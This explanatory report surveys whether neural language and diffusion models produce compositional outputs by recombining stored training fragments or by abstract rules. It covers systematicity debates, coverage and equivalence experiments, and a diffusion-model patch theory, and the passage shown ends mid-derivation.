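# Recombined fragments or abstract structure: how neural generative models produce compositional outputs

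## What are the two explanations of compositional behaviour?

A generative model is a neural network trained on many examples to produce new text, images or other data. Such models often produce combinations that were probably not in their training data. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) show a picture that the image generator DALL-E 3 made for the caption "a teddy bear on a skateboard in times square". They also cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, have a syntactic structure that appears nowhere in its training data.

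A model that produces compositional outputs may be reassembling specific pieces of its training data, or it may have learned general roles and rules that work for any content. The difference matters because it determines which new inputs the model can handle. A model that reassembles pieces fails when it has no suitable piece, even if the request looks simple. Cognitive scientists debated much the same question about human minds in the 1980s, and most of the vocabulary comes from that debate.

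### Language models and diffusion models

A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, given the preceding text. (The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words.) *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that during training, the network predicts the next word in a passage, the training program compares this prediction with the actual word, and the network's parameters are adjusted slightly to reduce the error. To generate text, the model picks a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer architecture, whose central mechanism is self-attention. At each position, the network computes a weight for every preceding word and combines the words' vectors in proportion to those weights. When the next word should be a verb, its subject may get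 a high weight even if it appears much earlier in the sentence. The training objective doesn't specify any grammar or rules, so if the network has learned any, it did so because they improved its predictions.

A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise. In training, a network learns to estimate the random noise, of varying strength, that a program has added to images. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's estimate to remove a little of it until a clean image remains. If p_t(x) is the probability density of an image x at noise level t, the network's output is, up to a scaling factor, the gradient ∇ log p_t(x). This gradient, called the score, gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises its probability fastest. A further input, the conditioner, steers the process. It can be a caption or a list of object positions.

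In both kinds of model, a "stored" fragment is one that the parameters encode and the network can reproduce, wholly or in part. Neither kind looks anything up in an archive of its training data.

### Productivity and systematicity

Compositional behaviour is the correct handling of a whole based on its parts and their arrangement. Traditionally, the principle behind it is that the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositionality decomposed* that this principle alone excludes nothing, since a system that treats every expression as one indivisible part with its own meaning does not violate it. Testing for compositional behaviour therefore requires a more definite criterion.

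Most later tests aim at two properties that come from Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the classical view that thinking operates on structured symbols against the connectionists, who modelled the mind as a network of simple units with weighted links. They first discuss productivity, the capacity to produce and understand an unbounded number of sentences. Nobody displays that capacity in full, so crediting people with it requires an idealisation. The connectionists Rumelhart and McClelland declined to make that idealisation, pointing out how badly people cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people have no trouble with a nursery-rhyme chain such as "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", even when it continues all the way back to Jack's house. They also noted that people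 often do better on hard sentences when they get more time or a pencil, which suggests that they are limited by memory rather than by their knowledge of the language.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not want their argument to depend on infinity, so they based it mainly on systematicity, meaning that the ability to handle one combination brings with it the ability to handle related ones. Someone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A traveller using a phrase book, by contrast, can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, since each entry is learned separately. Real speakers do not have such gaps, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that sentences, and the thoughts behind them, must consist of reusable constituents.

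Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, reads the link between the two abilities as counterfactual dependence, meaning that a thinker would not have one without the other. He imagines a mind with a separate, unstructured symbol for each thought: ◆ for "John loves John", ♥ for "John loves Mary", ♣ for "Mary loves John" and ♠ for "Mary loves Mary". If this mind loses ♥, nothing explains why it should lose ♣ as well. A mind that builds its thoughts from "John", "loves", "Mary" and a way of joining them would lose both thoughts together.

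Hupkes and colleagues turned this literature into five tests for trained networks. Two cover the properties above by checking whether a model recombines known parts and rules, and whether it handles sequences longer than any in its training data. The other three check whether the model composes locally or globally, whether its output stays the same when a word is replaced by a synonym, and whether it favours rules or exceptions during training. They kept the tests separate to examine each component of compositionality independently, so a model may be compositional in one sense but not in another.

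### The two accounts

Neither explanation has an agreed name. Researchers in different fields use terms such as patch mosaics, pattern matching, analogy, idiomatic processing and symbolic mechanisms, which do not correspond exactly. This report uses one label for each explanation, to cover what the related terms have in common.

On the mix-and-match account, a model builds new outputs by recombining specific fragments stored from training, such as image patches, word sequences or memorised input-output pairs. What works for one fragment does not automatically carry over to others. On the abstract-structure account, a model produces new outputs through operations over roles, variables or rules that apply to any suitable content.

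Both explanations say that a model recombines parts, so recombination alone is evidence for neither. They differ on whether the recombining operation depends on the particular content. Fodor and Pylyshyn give an example in a footnote. Suppose a network represents "John loves the girl" with three features, John-agent, loves and the-girl-patient, none of which has inner parts. The network can recombine these features into new sentences. But John-agent is no more related to John-patient than to has-a-handle, and a network may well have John-agent and lack John-patient. If the network instead represents the role (agent) separately from its filler (John), then John can fill the patient role as soon as the network has one. Vectors can also keep roles and fillers separate, for instance through the tensor product, which multiplies a role vector with a filler vector.

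The two explanations are less distinct than their labels suggest, because even a mix-and-match system needs some general operation, at least a procedure for making neighbouring pieces fit. They differ in how much of the result they attribute to that operation and how much to the stock of pieces.

### A small example

An experimenter might train an image model to draw coloured shapes from captions. Four colours (red, blue, green, yellow) and four shapes (square, circle, triangle, star) make sixteen pairs. The experimenter trains the model on twelve of them and holds out "red star", "blue triangle", "green circle" and "yellow square". The training data still includes every colour with three shapes and every shape in three colours, so it contains both the colour and the shape of each held-out pair.

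| Test | Mix-and-match account | Abstract-structure account |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pair: "blue triangle" | Depends on the fragments. Blue filling and a triangular outline may join cleanly, or the triangle comes out in a colour that triangles had in training. Success varies from pair to pair. | Success, at about the same rate for all four held-out pairs. |
| New word: "purple", which training pairs only with squares | Good purple squares. Purple stars are poor unless some stored fragment happens to bridge the two. | Purple stars nearly as good as purple squares, once the model treats "purple" as a colour. |
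| Longer phrase: a column of five objects, after training on two at most | Each object and its neighbour look right, but the number or order of the objects goes wrong. | Success if the rule can apply repeatedly, with a gradual decline where memory or precision runs short. |
| Rare pair: "yellow star", with only two training examples | Worse than common pairs, and better as examples of the pair or its close relatives accumulate. | About as good as common pairs, provided that both words are common. |

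Neither kind of system could handle a word that never occurred in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that vocabulary resembles a phrase book, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing what a deciduous conifer is. An abstract rule for joining one colour to one shape also does not cover columns of five. For that, the model needs a further rule that it can apply to the result of its own earlier steps.

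Holding out a pair of words is the least demanding test. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using a scale from the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley. A system has weak systematicity if it handles new combinations of words that have each appeared in the same position before. This is enough for "blue triangle", because "blue" has already appeared as a colour word before other shapes. Quasi-systematicity extends this ability to embedded clauses, but only for words that have appeared in the same position in a simple sentence during training. A system has strong systematicity if it can handle words in positions where they have never appeared. To test for this, an experimenter could train a model on captions such as "star above circle", never make a star the lower object, and then ask for "circle above star".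 Vegner and colleagues conjecture that weak systematicity yields no productivity, because a sentence of unseen length puts at least one word in a new position.

### Why correct outputs do not settle the matter

If the model draws all four held-out pairs correctly, it does what the abstract-structure account predicts, but a system that recombines fragments would do the same if it had suitable fragments. Millière similarly argues that large language models hardly ever make grammatical mistakes, but that their capacity for memorisation and pattern matching could in principle explain this without any deeper syntactic competence.

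Vegner and colleagues describe the difficulty using two properties that writers on neural networks often confuse. Behavioural systematicity is a pattern in what a system gets right. Representational systematicity is a property of the internal states that produce the behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about representational systematicity, while most modern benchmarks measure behavioural systematicity.

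Researchers have wrongly inferred representations from behaviour before. Psychologists used to show an animal two red shapes and let it choose between two blue shapes and a mixed pair. An animal that chose the blue pair seemed to grasp the relation "same". Later experiments showed that some animals solved the task without relational reasoning, by responding to entropy, roughly the amount of variety in a set of items. Models can also do well on a benchmark without the ability it is meant to test. In one version of SCAN, a set of artificial commands that Lake and Baroni published in 2018, the experimenters withheld 98% of the training commands. Each test command without a conjunction still appeared in the training set, eight times on average, evidently inside longer commands. Doing well on this version therefore requires weak systematicity at most.

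Failure is also hard to interpret. A small child who does not search for a hidden toy may know that it still exists but have lost interest. Similarly, a network can fail a test even though one of its components has systematic representations, because a later, unsystematic component spoils the result. When a task does require systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect only systems with structured representations to succeed. Vegner and colleagues think researchers should still confirm this by looking inside the network, because a system that succeeded without such representations would overturn the 1988 argument.

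### Structured representations do not guarantee systematicity

Finding that a network represents colours and shapes separately would not end the dispute, because it does not follow that the network can combine any colour with any shape. Aizawa showed this in an argument against the classical side.

Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell his example. A Turing machine, an idealised computer, has the symbols John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but blocks the reverse of each. The machine builds complex representations out of parts, and the parts and their order determine the meaning, so its representations are compositional by any ordinary definition. Yet it can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving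 John.

*Categorial Compositionality* (Phillips and Wilson, 2010) makes the same point with two grammars. The first has one general rule for "agent loves patient" and lets John or Mary fill either place, so it generates all four sentences or none. The second can put John and Mary in both places and can generate "John loves Mary", but it cannot generate "Mary loves John". A grammar with only the patterns "John loves X" and "X loves Mary", where X is John or Mary, has this gap.

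Aizawa concluded that a theory explains systematicity only if systematicity follows from the theory's central assumptions, without an extra assumption whose sole purpose is to fit the data. His example of a theory that fails this test is Ptolemy's astronomy, which could reproduce the apparent backward motion of the planets once it added small circles to their orbits. In the Sun-centred system, that motion follows from the relative positions of the Earth, the planets and the Sun. Phillips (2007), in *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, imagines that all networks with an even number of nodes are systematic and all those with an odd number are not. Saying that the mind is a network would then not explain its systematicity, and stipulating an even number of nodes would only restate the observation. Aizawa argued that classical theory needs a similar stipulation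 to exclude grammars like the second one.

Not everyone accepts such a high standard. Hadley noticed the same symmetry between the two camps but concluded that both explain systematicity, since each theory entails it once suitable assumptions are added. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, answers that entailment is not enough when the assumptions are arbitrary. Classicists have also denied that theirs is an extra assumption. They say their theory only ever posited grammars that generate exactly the thoughts a thinker can have. The natural reply, made in *Analogy, Cognitive Architecture and Universal Construction*, is that no one has yet given a principle that guarantees such grammars.

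Neither account of generative models explains systematicity without an auxiliary assumption. A network with separate roles and fillers may still fail to produce some combinations, and one with a dense enough stock of fragments may show no gaps on the tests that anyone happens to run. Phillips and Wilson observe that an auxiliary assumption stops being ad hoc once independent evidence supports it. Neural network researchers can get such evidence more easily than philosophers can, because they can change the training data and see whether gaps open where the assumption implies they should.

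### Positions between the two

Many proposals fall between a pure collage and a pure rule system. In one, the model relies on similarity to stored examples, or exemplars. It treats "blue triangle" as it treated the nearest cases in training, perhaps blue squares and green triangles, and it does worse as the nearest cases get further away. The model uses no explicit rule, but it is not limited to reusing exact pieces of its training data.

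A model might also use partly general templates. It might have one pattern for "[colour] square" that accepts any colour, a separate one for "[colour] star", and none that covers all shapes. Such a model is systematic in colour but "punctate" (Fodor and Pylyshyn's word for minds made of unconnected abilities) in shape. Templates fit Hadley's weak and quasi levels of systematicity well, because both levels tie a word to positions it has already occupied. With enough templates, a model can handle many inputs. Researchers can work out its coverage, which is the set of inputs it can reach from its training data by swapping fragments that behave alike.

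A model may also use different mechanisms for different inputs, retrieving frequent phrases whole and composing the rest. Human language is partly like this. The meaning of the idiom "kicked the bucket" does not come from its words, and Fodor and Pylyshyn treat it as an exception that does not undermine the general argument. Researchers cannot assume in advance which inputs are exceptions for a language model, so a result about common phrases may not apply to rare ones.

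Both accounts can also be right about the same network at different levels of description. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might implement a symbol system, much as transistors implement a program. Griffiths and colleagues favour a looser relation, in which symbolic rules describe the problem the network has to solve and the network's own processes approximate the solution. They add that people also follow rules imperfectly, which is a reason not to reject the abstract-structure account because of a single irregular error.

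### Evidence that could tell them apart

The simplest way to test the two explanations is to train a model on a controlled dataset. Nobody can search a large commercial model's training data for every relevant variant of a combination, so a claim that the combination is new usually relies on a guess. In a small experiment, the researcher decides which pairs the model sees, how often, and in which positions, and can vary one of these at a time. However, a small network trained on artificial data may work differently from a large one.

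A theory can also predict individual outputs. Many mechanisms could produce the same average accuracy on held-out pairs. If a theory predicts which fragments will make up a particular image, or which wrong colour a particular triangle will get, it is much less likely to match the output by chance.

The network's internal activations are a third source of evidence. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some quantity from them, such as an object's colour or the intermediate result of a two-step task. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

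Researchers can address that gap with causal interventions, in which they change an internal state or part of the architecture and observe the effect on the output. In the coloured-shapes model, they could replace the internal pattern for "blue" with the pattern for "red". If colour is a variable, the change should turn every shape red, including shapes in held-out pairs. If the model uses content-specific fragments, the change should work for some shapes and damage others. However, a forced change can push a network into states that it never enters in normal operation, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it usually works.

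## How far can recombining known fragments reach?

To test the mix-and-match account, researchers need to know in advance which new inputs a model could handle by recombining a given set of fragments. Early work on language models looked for fragments only afterwards, by checking how much the training data overlapped with the problems a model got right. Later work specifies exactly which inputs recombination can handle, at least for small artificial tasks, and then checks whether networks succeed only on those inputs.

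### Matching pieces of a computation

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that transformers solve multi-step problems by "linearized subgraph matching", which means recognising pieces of computation from training and stringing them together. They used three tasks: multiplying numbers of up to five digits, solving logic puzzles about which owner and pet belong to which house, and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to make the largest possible sum. Each problem has a computation graph, whose nodes are the values calculated on the way to the answer. For 7 × 49 = 343, these include 7 × 9 = 63, the carried 6, 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34.

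They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 puzzles. The model solved almost all new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on problems with wider or deeper graphs. Training it to write out every intermediate step did not prevent this. On multiplication, training for far longer than the model needed to learn the familiar sizes did not help either.

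Dziri and colleagues found evidence for matching by counting how often exact pieces of the model's computation occurred in the training data. Each piece consisted of one value in a graph that the model produced, together with everything that value depends on. Such pieces were significantly more frequent in the training data for problems the model solved than for problems it failed. Correct answers also seemed to depend less on the written steps than they should. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it had not trained on in that setting, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one error in the steps.

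This evidence leaves other explanations open. The count shows only a correlation, and Dziri and colleagues had no access to the model's activations to check it. Pieces that are common in training may also be easier. The collapse on larger problems would also occur in a model that had learned the right rule but applied it unreliably. As their own theoretical argument shows, if each of n independent steps fails with probability ε, all of them succeed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error at each step, the model would solve a ten-step problem about 90% of the time and a hundred-step problem about 37% of the time.

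Multiplication is also a poor task for isolating fragments because it has so much structure. The order of the factors does not matter, and the same operation recurs at every digit. A network could exploit either regularity, and its accuracy would not show which.

### Functional equivalence and coverage

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, raised this last objection against behavioural studies in general. They replaced the loose notion of pattern matching with a definition that depends only on the training data and the task, not on the network. Their definition is a precise version of the mix-and-match account.

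Their main example is a two-hop task, which takes three tokens and returns one:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The first step turns x₁ and x₂ into an intermediate value b, and the second step combines b with x₃. (A question about where the author of a novel was born has the same form.) The learner sees the three inputs and the final output, but never b. Suppose that both functions are arbitrary lookup tables and that training consists of four examples:

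| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| apple drum lamp | moon |
| candle fox lamp | moon |
| apple drum nail | salt |
| river shoe pearl | tulip |

"Apple drum" and "candle fox" give the same output in the one context they share, "lamp". If a learner therefore treats them as interchangeable, it can answer "candle fox nail", which it has never seen. It swaps in "apple drum", finds "apple drum nail" in its training data and gives the same output, "salt".

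The same learner cannot answer "river shoe nail". Suppose all three pairs have the intermediate value "kite", so the right answer is again "salt". The training data contain no evidence that "river shoe" shares this value with the other two pairs, because it occurs only with "pearl" and they never do. By the usual standard the input is still in-domain, since training included both steps: f₁(river, shoe) in the fourth example and f₂(kite, nail) in the third. Adding the training example "candle fox pearl" with the output "tulip" would let the learner replace "river shoe" with "candle fox", and then "candle fox" with "apple drum", reaching a known input in two swaps.

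Chang and colleagues generalise this in three definitions. Let D be the set of training inputs.

- Two fragments that occupy the same positions are functionally k-equivalent if D contains both of them in at least k identical contexts, and if they give the same output in every context they share.
- The substitution graph has a node for every possible input. An edge joins two inputs if one turns into the other when a fragment is swapped for a functionally k-equivalent one.
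- The k-coverage of D is the set of all inputs that some path in this graph connects to a training input.

The number k sets how much evidence a swap requires. The example used k = 1. With k = 2, no swap would be allowed, even after the fifth example, and coverage would shrink to the training data. A higher k can be safer because two pairs with different intermediate values can agree in one context by coincidence, and swapping them would then produce confident errors. For tasks of fixed length, an algorithm can compute the coverage, so researchers can list the inputs within reach before training.

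### Accuracy rises with the evidence

Chang and colleagues filled the tables for f₁ and f₂ at random so that substitution would be the main thing a network could learn. The main experiment used 50 tokens, so each table had 2,500 entries. They made 70% of the entries in each table available for training and drew 10,000 examples from the roughly 61,000 inputs that use only those entries. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2 from scratch.

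A learner that relied on a single shared context would have needed only 5,000 examples to cover every in-domain test input, but GPT-2 needed more. Chang and colleagues graded each test input by the highest k at which it still lies within coverage, and accuracy rose with k. The network learned well-supported inputs early, while those with little support improved late and slowly over 50,000 passes through the data. The evidence was thin, because 10,000 examples spread over about 1,750 available pairs give each pair fewer than six contexts, and two pairs with the same intermediate value share only about one of them on average. The mix-and-match account predicts this dependence on the number of examples for rare combinations.

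On inputs outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. Each of these inputs uses a table entry that never occurs in training. The entries are random, so no method could infer the missing one, and even a system that fully understood the two-step structure would have had to guess. The experiment therefore shows how a network behaves when substitution is almost its only option, but not whether it relies on substitution when a better option exists.

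### How much data full coverage takes

Chang and colleagues also worked out how large a training set must be before substitution reaches every in-domain input. For a two-hop task with n tokens and N randomly drawn examples, a learner that requires k shared contexts succeeds with high probability once N exceeds roughly nᶜ, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. When k is at least 2, the bound is tight up to logarithmic factors, so on some two-hop tasks a learner with fewer examples (but at least n²) will very probably fail.

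The exponent comes from random graph theory. About n pairs (x₁, x₂) lead to each intermediate value. Two of these pairs are linked if both appear in training with at least k of the same third tokens. Substitution works for all n pairs once these links connect them into one network. Each of the n³ possible inputs appears in training with probability p ≈ N/n³, so two pairs share any particular third token with probability p², and share k of them with probability about (np²)ᵏ/k!. Such graphs become connected when each node has about ln n links, which happens when n(np²)ᵏ/k! ≈ ln n. Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), apart from a logarithmic factor.

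To compare real networks with the theorem, Chang and colleagues looked for the smallest training set that let a model exceed 99% on in-domain tests soon after mastering its training data. They repeated this for vocabularies of 50 to 200 tokens and fitted the exponent. They also measured two tasks that the theorem does not cover. One requires computing two intermediate values in parallel and then combining them, and the other has three steps in a row.

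| Task | 68M parameters | 96M parameters | 1.5B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop | 2.13 | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| Parallel two-hop | 2.47 | 2.35 | 2.17 |
| Three-hop | 2.61 | 2.50 | 2.60 |

An exponent of 2.26 means that doubling the vocabulary multiplies the required data by almost five. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, GPT-2 went abruptly from failure to success at around 20,000 examples, roughly a third of all possible in-domain inputs. The exponent for Mamba, an architecture that uses a running internal state instead of attention, also fell in the predicted range, although training became unstable above 100 tokens.

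The agreement with theory is looser than it appears, because nobody fixed k in advance and a wide range of two-hop exponents between 2 and 2.5 would have counted as a success. The comparison across network sizes is more informative. On the two-hop and three-hop tasks, the amount of data needed grew just as fast with vocabulary size for a network with about twenty times as many parameters. Chang and colleagues say this is also true of the parallel task, but the exponent for that task falls with every increase in network size.

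### An intermediate variable built from fragments

The internal workings of these networks complicate the contrast between the two accounts. For each pair (x₁, x₂), Chang and colleagues took the vector that GPT-2 computes at the second token. In the third layer, the vectors of pairs with the same intermediate value lay close together and apart from the rest. Test inputs supported by more shared contexts formed tighter clusters, while inputs outside coverage formed none.

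A causal intervention confirmed that the network uses these clusters. The experimenters ran the model on one input and replaced a single internal vector with the corresponding vector from an input with a different intermediate value. Replacing the vector at the second token in the lower layers shifted the output towards the other input's answer.

A network that generalises by substitution develops an internal state that encodes the intermediate value, even though that value never appears in its training data. Later layers combine this state with the third token whichever pair produced it, as they should if the state is an abstract variable. But a pair joins a cluster only through contexts it shares with other pairs. The network applies the second step to a variable but memorises the first case by case, which is almost unavoidable when f₁ is random.

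Finding an intermediate variable therefore does not by itself count against the mix-and-match account, but a pair that joins the right cluster without evidence specific to that pair would.

Failing to find such a variable does not prove that it is absent either. The logit lens, a common technique that translates internal vectors directly into vocabulary tokens, did not reveal the clusters because they did not line up with the token for b. The vectors became readable after Chang and colleagues used a single table for both steps and added all 2,500 one-step examples to the training data. They credit the one-step examples, though they made both changes at once.

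### When one token acts along two paths

Substitution runs into trouble if a token affects the output in more than one way. Chang and colleagues tested this with a task in which the second step uses x₂ again:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂, x₃)

"Apple drum" and "candle fox" still share the intermediate value "kite", but they are no longer interchangeable, because the second step also depends on whether x₂ is "drum" or "fox". Pairs are now interchangeable only if they share both the intermediate value and the second token. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. It splits the evidence into much smaller groups, so coverage is lower than in the plain two-hop task at any training set size.

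GPT-2 failed to generalise fully on this task even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 examples that exist. Neither the 1.5-billion-parameter version nor Mamba did better. One model reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but its vectors clustered by the combination of b and x₂, with no sign of a common state for b alone.

Part of this follows from the random tables. Outputs for inputs with "drum" in second place carry no information about outputs for inputs with "fox", so no learner that sees only final outputs could discover that the two groups share an intermediate value. But in many natural tasks, the second step would treat the two cases in related ways, and a network might use that relationship.

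Chain-of-thought training supplies some of the missing information by making the model output b before t. Models trained this way needed far less data. The exponent for the three-hop task fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and tasks with two, three and five steps had nearly the same exponent with chain-of-thought training. Chang and colleagues suggest that writing out the intermediate values turns one long problem into a series of one-step problems.

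Path ambiguity remained a problem, however. The model did better than before on the two-path task but did not reach full accuracy under training conditions that were enough for the plain two-hop task, and its vectors for b still varied with x₂. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model still lacks evidence for treating pairs with the same b alike, since their final outputs can differ in this task. They also suggest that path ambiguity may partly explain why language models have had difficulty with planning, where one action can affect later steps in several ways, but they did not test this.

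### What lies beyond substitution

Chang and colleagues describe two further mechanisms that could let a network go beyond the limits of coverage. They present the list as preliminary and did not run experiments to distinguish the three mechanisms.

Property-based generalisation uses a fact about a function that holds for all its inputs. Suppose the order of x₁ and x₂ never matters to f₁. A network that had learned this and the answer to "apple drum nail" could also answer "drum apple nail", even if "drum apple" had never occurred in training. A learner that relies on substitution would first need to see "drum apple" in a context it shares with another pair. The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A", looks like a case where property-based generalisation is missing, because sentences in one direction provide no functional equivalence for the other.

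Shared-operator generalisation reuses one operation in different places. If f₁ and f₂ are the same table, learning in the second step that "kite" and "nail" give "salt" also determines the first step's output for "kite nail". The main experiments ruled this out by using a separate random table for each step. Chang and colleagues cite earlier findings that Transformers generalise better on some compositional tasks when their design encourages them to reuse the same computation.

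Both mechanisms belong to the abstract-structure account, because what the network learns applies to content that has no supporting examples of its own. Coverage thus gives a practical way to test the dispute, since a network that reliably answers inputs that substitution cannot reach must be using something other than substitution. The test requires complete knowledge of the training data, and the definitions so far apply only to inputs of fixed length.

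### New sequences that compute old functions

In the experiments with random tables, strategies other than substitution could help a network little. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied a task where a network could do better by composing. Their models receive a list of named operations and a string of letters, and must output the result of applying the operations in order. The models are tested on lists that never occurred in training.

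Pruthi and colleagues point out that a new list of this kind can compute an old function. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as taking that letter first and then sorting the single letter. They call two lists composition equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Composition equivalence relates whole tasks, whereas Chang and colleagues' functional equivalence relates fragments of the input to one fixed task.

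One set of six operations consisted of random letter-substitution tables, chosen so that no two lists of operations compute the same function. The other contained six ordinary string operations, such as sorting, extracting the vowels and joining two strings. With these, many lists compute the same function as another list. The models were small GPT-2-style transformers. Direct models learned only from final outputs, and step-by-step models also learned from intermediate results. In the basic experiment, both kinds were trained on 80% of the lists of a given length and tested on the other 20%.

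With the substitution tables, direct models scored 0% on new lists of operations at every length from two to six, although they did well on new strings when they had trained on the list. Step-by-step models were almost perfect. Pruthi and colleagues then added an operation that does nothing. Direct models became nearly perfect, because a test list now often differed from a training list only in the position of that operation.

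The 0% is more informative than chance performance on Chang and colleagues' control inputs, because here the training data contained the answer. If ab means "apply b, then a", then ab equals (ac)(dc)⁻¹(db), since every substitution table is reversible. Three trained lists can therefore determine the result of one the model has never seen. A learner that represented each operation as a separate function could have used this relation. The direct models did not, and a larger, twelve-layer version showed the same pattern.

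For the string operations, Pruthi and colleagues varied how many test lists had an equivalent in training. They put two lists in the same group if their outputs agreed on at least 1% of 1,000 random strings. For lists of six operations, accuracy was close to zero when training and test had no group in common (the paper's figures range from 0.4% to 4%). It rose to 10% when half of the equivalences were shared, 45% when 70% were, and 78% when all were. A fine-tuned version of Gemma 3-1B, a pretrained model from Google, followed the same trend.

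Training on one equivalent list is often not enough. In a variant with the substitution tables and the idle operation, each function had seven equivalent lists, and models had to train on four or five of them before they could handle the rest. The number of examples matters here, much as the number of shared contexts does in the two-hop task.

The 1% threshold is very strict, since it treats two lists as equivalent even if they disagree on 99% of strings. Pruthi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with higher thresholds:

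| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy with no equivalences shared | Accuracy with all shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The 84% in the last row may not reflect composition, because at that threshold a "new" list can agree with a trained one on up to 95% of strings. A model that ran the most similar list from training could therefore score almost 95%. In every row except the first, where the paper's figures disagree, the accuracy without shared equivalences is below what such copying could achieve. This fits a model that relies on similarity to stored examples.

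Step-by-step models have a different weakness. Their accuracy depends on module coverage, which Pruthi and colleagues define by how closely each operation's positions and neighbours in the test match those in training. They measure the mismatch in position by comparing how often each operation occupies each place in the list, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. As this mismatch grew, accuracy fell steadily for both step-by-step and direct models. A general rule for sorting should work equally well whether sorting comes first or fourth. These models behaved more like systems with weak systematicity, which can use a word only in positions where it appeared in training.

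Equivalences also gave step-by-step models a shortcut on the string operations, where they often produced the right final output after wrong intermediate ones. The substitution tables offer no such shortcut, and on them final and step-by-step accuracy matched exactly. Similar shortcuts may explain some of the correct products with faulty working that Dziri and colleagues found.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should count a combination as unseen only if it computes a function absent from the training data. They tested this on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with several solutions each, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3-8B to predict what a program outputs. Accuracy on nine selected functions rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other implementations of the same functions, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the function names with random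 strings did not change this pattern. The evidence is weaker than in the artificial tasks, because they could not control what Llama had seen in pretraining, and the implementations sometimes differed greatly in structure. They do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement.

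## How do diffusion models build new images from training patches?

For images, the natural fragments are patches, small blocks of neighbouring pixels. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out what a diffusion model would generate if it could only recombine patches from its training images. Their formula takes a training set and a sample of random noise and returns the image a network should make from that noise, so researchers can test the mix-and-match account one image at a time.

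### Why a perfect score reproduces only training images

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a clean image y and makes a noisy version x:

x = √a · y + √(1 − a) · noise

The number a falls from 1 to 0 as the noise level rises, so the image fades while the noise grows. By learning to predict the noise, the network learns the score, which is the direction in which x becomes more probable fastest, without being given it during training. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) explains that this works because the training target is random but its average for a given input is the score (for noise prediction, up to a known factor).

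For a finite training set, the score has an exact formula. The noisy versions of a training image yᵢ form a Gaussian cloud centred on √a · yᵢ, and the distribution of all noisy images is the average of these clouds. Taking the gradient of its logarithm gives

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (√a · yᵢ − x) / (1 − a)

with weights

wᵢ ∝ exp( −‖x − √a · yᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a) )

scaled to add up to 1. The weight wᵢ is the probability that x came from training image yᵢ. Each term in the sum pulls x towards one faded training image, in proportion to that probability.

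Generation starts from pure noise and follows these pulls until no noise remains. If x is slightly closer to one training image than to the others, that image has a larger weight and pulls harder. This brings x closer to it, which raises its weight again. One weight soon approaches 1, and the process ends on that training image. It has to end on a training image because exactly reversing the noising process recovers the distribution that existed before noise was added, which contains only the training images.

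A network that reached the lowest possible training loss would therefore just output training images at random. New images can only come from errors in the network's estimate of the score. These errors must be systematic, since arbitrary ones would produce damaged images instead of sensible new ones.

### What changes when each pixel depends only on its neighbourhood

Kamb and Ganguli trace the errors to two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The first is locality, meaning that each output pixel depends only on a limited region of the input, its receptive field. The second is translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They then derive the score estimate that minimizes mean squared error under these two constraints.

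Take locality first. Let x(u) be the value of pixel u and x[u] the patch of x centred on it. To compute the ideal score at u, a model needs the expected clean value of that pixel given the whole noisy image. A local model has only the patch, so its best estimate is the expected clean value given the patch. The formula becomes

s(u) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (√a · yᵢ(u) − x(u)) / (1 − a)

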